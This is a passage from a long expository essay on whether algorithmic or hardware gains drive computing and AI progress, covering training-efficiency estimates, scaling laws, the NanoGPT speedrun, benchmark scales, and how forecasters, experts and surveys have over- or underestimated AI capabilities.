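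He found it most plausible that hardware gains drive algorithm gains. Researchers have many ideas for better methods and can test more of them on faster machines. Some better methods also have so much overhead that they help only once machines are fast enough. Sherry and Thompson's results suggest that hardware growth also makes known algorithms more useful, because faster machines let people work on larger inputs, where the same improvement in a formula gives a larger speedup. The SAT experiment fits this explanation, since new solvers gained far more from the new server than old ones did.

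Algorithms and hardware may seem to have improved at similar rates partly because of the fields chosen for comparison. Solvers and chess programs improved about as fast as hardware, but developers in these fields competed on speed for decades. Sherry and Thompson found no common rate across algorithm families. Almost half did not improve, while others improved by huge factors.

If Hanson's explanation is right, gains for programs that run on a single core should slow down, because single cores have nearly stopped improving, while gains for parallel programs should continue. Stockfish does not obviously fit this prediction, since its software has gained several doublings since 2021. But since 2020 Stockfish has judged positions with a small neural network, which its developers train on powerful modern hardware. Faster machines may therefore still have driven the gain, through the computing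 used to develop the program.

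## Measurements of AI training

A neural network, like the one Stockfish now uses to judge positions, contains many numbers called parameters, which training adjusts little by little until the network does its task well. To measure algorithmic progress in AI, researchers choose a level of performance and compare how many floating-point operations (FLOP) the best methods of different years need to reach it.

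OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reported that the computation needed to train a neural network to AlexNet's performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency gain of about 72% a year. Moore's law would have given only an 11-fold gain over the same period.

Language models are harder to compare because the old ones were evaluated on different tests. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI collected results from hundreds of models and used statistics to separate the effect of more computing from the effect of later methods. It estimated that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling in efficiency every eight or nine months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a correction that may reduce this estimate tenfold. The models with the best methods also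 tended to use the most computing, so the analysis may attribute some of the gains from computing to methods.

### One scale for many tests

Most AI tests, or benchmarks, become useless within a few years because every new model gets nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the score approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. They choose the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can be compared because other models took both tests.

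To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, difficulty 0 and slope 1. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and a predicted WinoGrande score of 83%. GPT-5, from 2025, has a capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93%. The two models' scores differ much more on harder tests.

Ho and colleagues also give a formula that converts the scale into working time. They fitted it to METR's estimates of how long a person takes to do programming tasks that an AI model can complete about half the time. The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports the same figures from METR.

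To find how much of the rise came from better methods, Ho and colleagues first measured the effect of computing alone. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained by one recipe. Within a family, capability rose on average by 0.168 each time computing grew by a factor of e (about 2.72), so ten times the computing added about 0.39. The leading models improved by 0.297 a year more than their extra computing could account for. Getting that gain from computing alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much computing each year. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate that the computing needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year.

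The uncertainty is very large. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The calculation depends on a slope from twelve models made by one company. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates of factors from 3 to 60 a year. The highest comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, where a commenter objects that it depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers used huge amounts of computing to compensate for inefficient methods. Later models caught up with them using far less computing. That reduction is real, but it is weak evidence of how fast the best methods improve.

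### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the gain from better methods. Pueyo (2026), in *The $100M Worker*, assumes that each year AI hardware improves 2.5-fold, spending doubles, and methods improve roughly threefold (0.4 to 0.5 powers of ten). Over two years, hardware contributes a factor of 6.25, spending 4, and methods 9, so effective compute grows 225-fold. This adds about 0.91 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, slightly more than the distance from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

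The result depends heavily on the rate for methods, which is the least certain of the three:

| Yearly gain from methods | Gain from methods in two years | Growth of effective compute in two years |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 25 |
| 3-fold | 9 | 225 |
| 6-fold | 36 | 900 |
| 20-fold | 400 | 10,000 |

Pueyo's hardware rate is also high. The performance per dollar of gaming cards grew 23% a year between 2017 and 2022. At that rate, hardware would contribute a factor of 1.5 instead of 6.25, and the total in the second row would be about 54.

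Multiplying the three factors assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. The scaling experiments below show that this is not always true.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In 2024 the programmer Keller Jordan began a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Because the hardware and the target result are fixed, training times can be compared directly, without most of the statistical estimation. The starting program was OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019.

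The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text it has not trained on. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over the text. A loss of 3.28 means a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27. Entrants have to repeat their runs so that a single lucky run doesn't count.

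The table shows some of the records.

| Date | Minutes | Main change since the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | starting program |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | better step sizes, and a newer way to mark the position of each token |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the parameters |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | several small changes to the network's design |
| 6 November 2024 | 8.2 | extra connections that skip layers |
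| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 | a much longer stretch of text in each step |
| January 2025 | 2.99 | further adjustments of the same kinds |

That is a 15-fold speedup in under eight months on the same hardware, and contestants have since lowered the time further. The gain came from many modest steps, few of which cut the time by more than a third. Some steps tuned the code without changing the learning method.

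A yearly rate calculated from this record would be misleading. The starting program used a design from 2019, so part of the gain came from adopting techniques that were already common, such as the newer position marks. Every change also suited a network of about 124 million parameters and a run of a few minutes, and contestants could test many ideas against the same target. But at least one discovery, Muon, worked at a far larger size. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

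### Scaling laws

A scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as the computing used to train it grows. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known ones for language models in 2020. No model can bring the loss to zero, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The loss above this minimum shrinks as a power of the computing: excess loss = a × C^(−s), where C is the computing and a and s are constants.

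In their own experiments, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the floor at 1.9 and s at 0.093. With that exponent, each tenfold increase in computing removes 19% of the remaining excess loss. Halving the excess takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700 times the computing, and halving it again takes another 1,700 times, or about 3 million times in all. With Google DeepMind's widely used 2022 estimate of s, 0.154, each halving takes about 90 times the computing.

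AI kept improving despite a curve like this, which in the 2010s would have been a fair reason to expect it to stall. Developers multiplied the computing they used, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Small reductions in loss also turned out to bring large gains in ability, so capability on the scale of Ho and colleagues rises steadily when computing is multiplied steadily. These trends don't show how long developers can afford to keep multiplying it.

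A better method can change a scaling law in two ways. If it lowers a and leaves s alone, it saves the same fraction of computing at every size. If it raises s, the saving grows with the size of the run. To test which had happened, Gundlach and colleagues trained networks with 1.6 to 29 million parameters in three designs. The first was the LSTM, the usual language network before 2017, which reads a text token by token and keeps a running summary. The second was a modern transformer, which relates each token directly to the earlier ones, and the third was a transformer with four later improvements undone.

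The two transformers had almost the same exponent, so the later improvements saved about the same fraction of compute at every scale. In small runs, all the tested changes together, including the move from the LSTM, reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate savings.

The LSTM had a worse exponent than the transformers. It needed 7.9 times as much computing as the modern transformer at an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much at an excess loss of 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to the scale of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, implies that switching from the LSTM to the modern transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352. In 2020 Kaplan and his colleagues recommended using extra computing mostly for larger networks, but DeepMind showed in 2022 that the amount of training text should grow equally fast. This correction gave another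 factor of 3.7. The remaining changes contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360, or 11.7 doublings. The switch to the transformer and the correction to Kaplan's advice, which both depend on scale, account for 10.4 of these doublings.

At around 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of inventions may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 expected from Moore's law over ten years. The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as a baseline. A certain type of transformer becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, merely because developers train larger ones. But it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so its yearly progress against that baseline is zero.

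The main weakness of the 352-fold estimate is that it is extrapolated from networks thousands of times smaller than the leading models of 2023, so a small error in the exponents changes it a lot. Researchers also spent years finding good settings for large transformers but not for large LSTMs, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge.

Patel and Han (2026) reached a similar result in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published model recipe and a published collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined factor is about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year, well below the estimate of six a year for leading models. Their tests were fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and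 they suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost any text.

### Whether methods or computing deserve the credit

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods that make use of more computing have always eventually outperformed the alternatives. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but simpler methods based on search and learning overtook these programs once computers were fast enough.

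The experiments with the LSTM suggest that people who read the essay as saying algorithms don't matter are misreading it. The transformer was an algorithmic advance whose main advantage was that it made better use of additional computing. Patel and Han make a similar point about other model research, which they think mattered less for saving FLOP than for keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

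On this view, algorithmic progress would slow down if computing power stopped growing, as Gundlach and colleagues cautiously conclude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counters that developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up at the time. If computing power were fixed, they might look for and find methods suited to that limit, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The records can't settle this because computing power grew throughout the period they cover.

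In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan responded to an OpenAI proposal to limit AI development by a shared measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he argued that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He said that most Claude models of 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure.

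That much computing would take 100,000 H100 chips about 35 days at a third of their peak speed. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At a third of peak speed, that is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a Claude model below Kaplan's line used at most about five times the computing of GPT-4. By the slope Ho and colleagues found, five times the computing adds 0.27 to capability. GPT-5 was 1.05 above GPT-4, and the Claude models of 2026 are stronger still. If the figures are right, most of the improvement in those models came from something other than a larger training run.

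There are reasons for caution about Anthropic's statement that it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training, so that compute is not left out. But Vladimir Nesov replies there that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Claude Fable, to have used more, and Anthropic has not published the figure for each model. Anthropic's interests are also mixed. Since June 2026 it has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for regulating large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a change it expects to affect it more than most of its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

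Kaplan also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Even if a method took a thousand experimental runs to find, the measurements count all the computing it saves in the final run as an algorithmic gain. Kaplan's claim is therefore about the size of single training runs, and it doesn't show that AI would have improved as fast with less computing overall. Hanson's suggestion that hardware drives algorithmic gains fits these facts as well as it fits chess.

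Reinforcement learning explains much of the gain in capability that the loss doesn't reflect. Companies measure the loss after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The table gives pretraining losses and scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 凤凰网 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
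| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The two companies measure loss on different texts, so their losses are comparable only within each company. OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o, although the two predict text almost equally well. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. It was also a very large model, and Transformer reports that its successor, GPT-5, used less computing for pretraining. This was partly because chips were scarce and partly because companies had found more efficient ways to turn computing into performance.

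### The current pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the method of Ho and colleagues to new results, on a scale with larger numbers for convenience. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and it later reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was about level. That rise of 20 points in a year is faster than the trend since September 2024, about 14 points a year, which was already faster than before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, roughly when companies began to concentrate on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length before answering.

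Companies' unreleased models are further ahead. Anthropic's strongest internal model of November 2026 scores 186.3 on the company's version of the index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A METR report on the company, summarised in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

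The loss has fallen faster too. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributes most of this to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. The capability index has not sped up nearly as much, so a given fall in loss doesn't translate into a fixed gain in ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the sudden change may come from OpenAI's way of measuring, but doubts it.

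### What the measurements miss

Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI capability has no unit like a degree of temperature. The step from 154 to 174 may not be as large as the step from 134 to 154, so claims that progress is accelerating depend partly on the choice of scale. Agreement between several scales makes such claims more credible, and METR's task lengths also show an acceleration in 2024. But METR's estimates become very imprecise when a model can do nearly every task in the set. Lee reports that METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66.

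Benchmarks also consist of tasks that a program can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work, where tasks are messier. He finds that the length of the tasks AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predict. This is a strong objection to using benchmark scores to measure useful work. It doesn't undermine comparisons of training efficiency, which need only a fixed standard, as long as developers don't optimize for the benchmark.

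Developers can raise a model's score on a particular test by training for it, without a matching gain elsewhere. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one for identifying where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. They take this as weak evidence that companies specialise. If a benchmark set contains a lot of mathematics and programming, as theirs probably does, a company that concentrates on those subjects will appear to have made more general progress than it has. Kaplan raises a related problem with using the loss as a legal limit, which is that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost because customers don't pay for a low loss.

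Finally, measurements against a fixed result miss abilities that didn't exist when the result was chosen. Pachocki describes new abilities appearing as the loss of OpenAI's models fell. At about 0.99 a model could hold a fluent conversation, and at about 0.91 it could reason usefully in steps. When the company moved to a model at about 0.76, that model began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more by 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

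## Forecasts and surveys of what computers can do

Unlike Pachocki, many people have predicted what computers would be able to do by a particular date. Comparing those predictions with what happened is the most direct test of whether people underestimate computers.

### How people judge growth

People may underestimate computing power because it has grown exponentially for decades and they are bad at judging exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria told participants that an index of pollution was 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years from 1970 to 1974, and asked them to estimate its 1979 value intuitively. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so at that rate the index would reach about 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants guessed less than half the correct value, and in some conditions two-thirds guessed less than a tenth.

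In *Extrapolation of exponential time series*, Wagenaar and Timmers describe these guesses with a simple model in which people multiply by a constant factor at each step but use less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone who uses exactly a fifth treats 2.7-fold growth as 1.2-fold growth and puts the 1979 index at about 400. Showing people more points of the series did not help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that the error fell considerably when people saw a decreasing series, such as land per person instead of people per square kilometre. In a later experiment, economists offered participants a spreadsheet for such calculations. Participants were willing to pay $4.59 for it on average, although it did not improve their answers.

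Transistors per chip doubled 25 times between 1971 and 2022, a 33-million-fold increase. Someone who made the error of using a fifth of the exponent would have expected five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

But the pollution question has a correct answer only if the growth continues, and real pollution could hardly rise 150-fold in five years. Some people may have guessed low because they reasonably doubted that pollution could grow so much, rather than because they miscalculated. Professional forecasters also plot trends and do calculations, so an error of intuition won't necessarily affect them. Forecasting contests can show whether they underestimate computers.

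### The MATH benchmark

In 2021 a group that included Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, released MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. In August 2021 Steinhardt paid for a contest in which 60 to 70 forecasters predicted the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. The table compares their predictions for June 2022 with the results.

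| Benchmark | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected scores on MATH to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was fast. The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges the forecasters had given a 90% probability. Progress was slower than they expected on altered images, which test whether a model is robust.

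The prizes were small, about $80 per person for each benchmark, so the forecasters may not have tried hard. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The score models reached in June 2022 was already higher than Samotsvety thought likely for 2026, at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for that year.

Forecasters then adjusted their predictions. Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the best MATH score of June 2023 was 69.6%, close to the middle of both his own forecast and Metaculus's. But the contest's forecasters missed MMLU by a wide margin for the second time. Metaculus is not reliably good at such questions either. Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasts only narrowly beat chance in a broader tournament on AI progress.

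### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on forecasting risks to humanity. Some were specialists in AI or another of the tournament's subjects. Others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests, mostly about geopolitics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the first 38 outcomes. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to what happened in AI.

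| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models caused all four outcomes in the table, so the outcomes are far from independent and are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they were independent, the superforecasters' joint probability for them would have been about one in 32,000. The surprise was larger for the superforecasters than for people who worked on AI.

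The same people overestimated progress elsewhere, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extends the current trend.

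A self-selected group predicted AI benchmark results for 2025 well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* evaluates forecasts from 421 people, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter, half of whom expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a hacking benchmark (62%, against an actual 82%) and too high for a benchmark on fixing software (88%, against 80.9%).

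Their largest error was about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, and the total was $30.4 billion. Many had reasoned that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. They had the wrong growth rate, which differs from the error that Wagenaar and Sagaria found, since over a single year there is little compounding to misjudge.

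Epoch AI added Tier 4, the most difficult set of problems in FrontierMath, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. In 2025 only 23% of experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected FrontierMath to be saturated by the end of 2030.

### What AI researchers expected

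For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 when AI would reach various milestones. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, by 2061.

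Later surveys repeated the question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found even odds by 2060 in a 2019 survey. It also followed a small group who had answered in 2016, and their date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the date had hardly moved by 2022, when it was 2060, but jumped to 2047 in the autumn of 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those last two surveys.

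The dates themselves are not very reliable, because they depend on the wording of the question. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the forecasts were 2047 and 2116. They also asked half of the respondents how probable human-level AI was by certain years, and the other half in which years its probability would reach certain levels. These questions are logically equivalent, but the typical answers were 34 years and 17 years. The wording changed the forecast more than seven years of progress in AI had. Changes over time in the answers to the same question, such as the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023, are better evidence.

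Predictions about single tasks are easier to check. This table gives some from 2016, with rough figures for how long each task took.

| Task | Years expected | Years it took |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 3 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 5.6 | more than 7 |
| Write simple programs, such as quicksort, in Python | 8.2 | 5 |
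| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 9.6 | 6 to 7 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 33.8 | 9 to 10 |
| Routinely prove new theorems worth publishing in top journals | 43.4 | about 10 |

The last column involves judgement. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded the whole list, described deciding when AI had first achieved something as hard and subjective. The last row counts the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, and one could argue about whether they satisfy "routinely". But no reasonable grading would bring the two mathematical forecasts close to the outcome. The laundry forecast erred in the other direction, since researchers in 2023 still placed that achievement in the future.

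The 2023 respondents again underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. They thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Work with AI produced a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, three years after the survey.

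Other groups had also expected such a proof to come later. The 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035 for an AI system solving one independently.

Even so, some of the pessimistic forecasts may technically turn out to be correct. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that under the panel's question, a problem counts as solved only once the Clay institute agrees, which requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. He therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, and that forecast will almost certainly score well although the proof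 already exists. The median expert gave about 20% for 2030. The only earlier award, for the Poincaré conjecture, took seven years, so the question could still resolve as "no" in 2030. Mayland himself gave 40%, partly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away, which was too early by only a few months.

### Predictions that proved too high

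In 1958 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39 years later. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that people can do. Slow hardware is one reason these predictions failed. The fastest computer of 1965, the CDC 6600, performed about 3 million FLOP per second. Byrnes considers 10¹⁴, about 30 million times as many, more than enough for human-level AI. Not all of Simon's colleagues shared his optimism. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a survey by Donald Michie in which most respondents in 1973 thought that something like human-level AI was at least 50 years away.

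In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, deep learning would read images better than they could. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and many employ more than they did then. Hinton assumed that better image-reading software would make radiologists unnecessary, but they also examine patients, carry out procedures and advise other doctors.

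Driverless cars also took longer than their makers promised. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. Mayland expects that share to double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, while the median expert on the panel expects 7.3% in 2027. Mayland thinks others underestimate how long it takes to build cars and get permission city by city. He compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges.

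AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and judged four wrong. One was Hinton's. The others were that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Some of these forecasts missed narrowly. For example, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the head of Anthropic's programming tool said in January 2026 that AI was writing almost all of the company's code.

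### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The clearest case of overestimation comes from an experiment METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Before starting, the programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%. Outside specialists in economics and machine learning expected a cut of almost 40%. The tools instead made the tasks take 19% longer.

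After finishing, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time, although it had slowed them down. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the confidence interval runs from tasks taking 2% longer to 39% longer. The programmers were also working on code they already knew very well, where a tool has the least to add.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and some people declined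 to take part. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably added to the problem.

TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help most. So the developers had some idea of where AI would help, but not of how much. Since people misjudged their own speed so badly in 2025, self-reported gains from AI are weak evidence at any company.

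### What the public and the theorists believe

The optimists' claim covers laypeople as well as experts. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), readers of an online article about a poker program expected human-level AI decades earlier than specialists in AI and robotics did. These readers are not a representative sample of the public, but the result does not fit the idea that laypeople always expect less than experts do.

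More recent surveys show the reverse. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked members of the public, AI experts and superforecasters the same questions in April and May 2026. One was when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at programming tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts in 2022, but now expected faster progress.

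The three groups agreed more closely about the immediate future. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, and the other two groups' medians were 3.4 and 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The doubling had taken less than three weeks, though all three groups had expected it to take about eight months.

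Theorists' opinions about P versus NP are harder to evaluate because the problem is still open. William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled them three times, and the share who believed that P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. The growing agreement rested largely on the failure to find fast algorithms, not on any theorem that brought a solution close. The same kind of failure was the main evidence for the exponential time hypothesis, which an AI has since refuted, though P ≠ NP is a much weaker assumption.

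### Which tasks people misjudged

Computers became good at mathematics, examinations and hacking contests earlier than most forecasters expected. Laundry robots, driverless cars and the replacement of radiologists came later than expected or have not come yet. Programs can attempt a mathematics problem millions of times and often check the answer automatically, so companies can train models on mathematics quickly. Cars and robots have to work in messy conditions where mistakes have serious consequences, and their makers also have to build machines and satisfy regulators.

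Forecasters often judged how hard a task would be for computers by how hard it is for people. Researchers surveyed in 2016 thought AI would fold laundry 28 years before it matched the best Putnam entrants. They expected machines to replace truck drivers in 10 to 13 years, but put the automation of their own job, AI research, 80 to 124 years away, depending on where they had studied. Roboticists had long known that human difficulty is a misleading guide. Moravec's paradox, named after Hans Moravec, is that computers can be good at things people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at things a small child does without effort. The paradox explains the errors about laundry and mathematics, but not all the others. For example, forecasters also underestimated revenue, which depends on customers and contracts.

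In the METR trial, programmers made a different kind of error. They correctly judged that AI could write useful code, but misjudged how much time they would spend instructing it and correcting its work. People can therefore overestimate how much a model helps them now, even if they underestimate what it will soon be able to do.

### Why memorable cases mislead

A list of famous predictions is not enough to determine whether people more often overestimate or underestimate computers. The AI Forecast Ledger collects what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which come mostly from company leaders and celebrated scientists who expect something dramatic soon. Sceptics who think a task is decades away rarely name a date or make headlines, so few of their errors can end up in the ledger. Simon's and Hinton's predictions are famous partly because they were specific. People who collect underestimates,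 such as Kolmogorov's conjecture about multiplication, are similarly selective.

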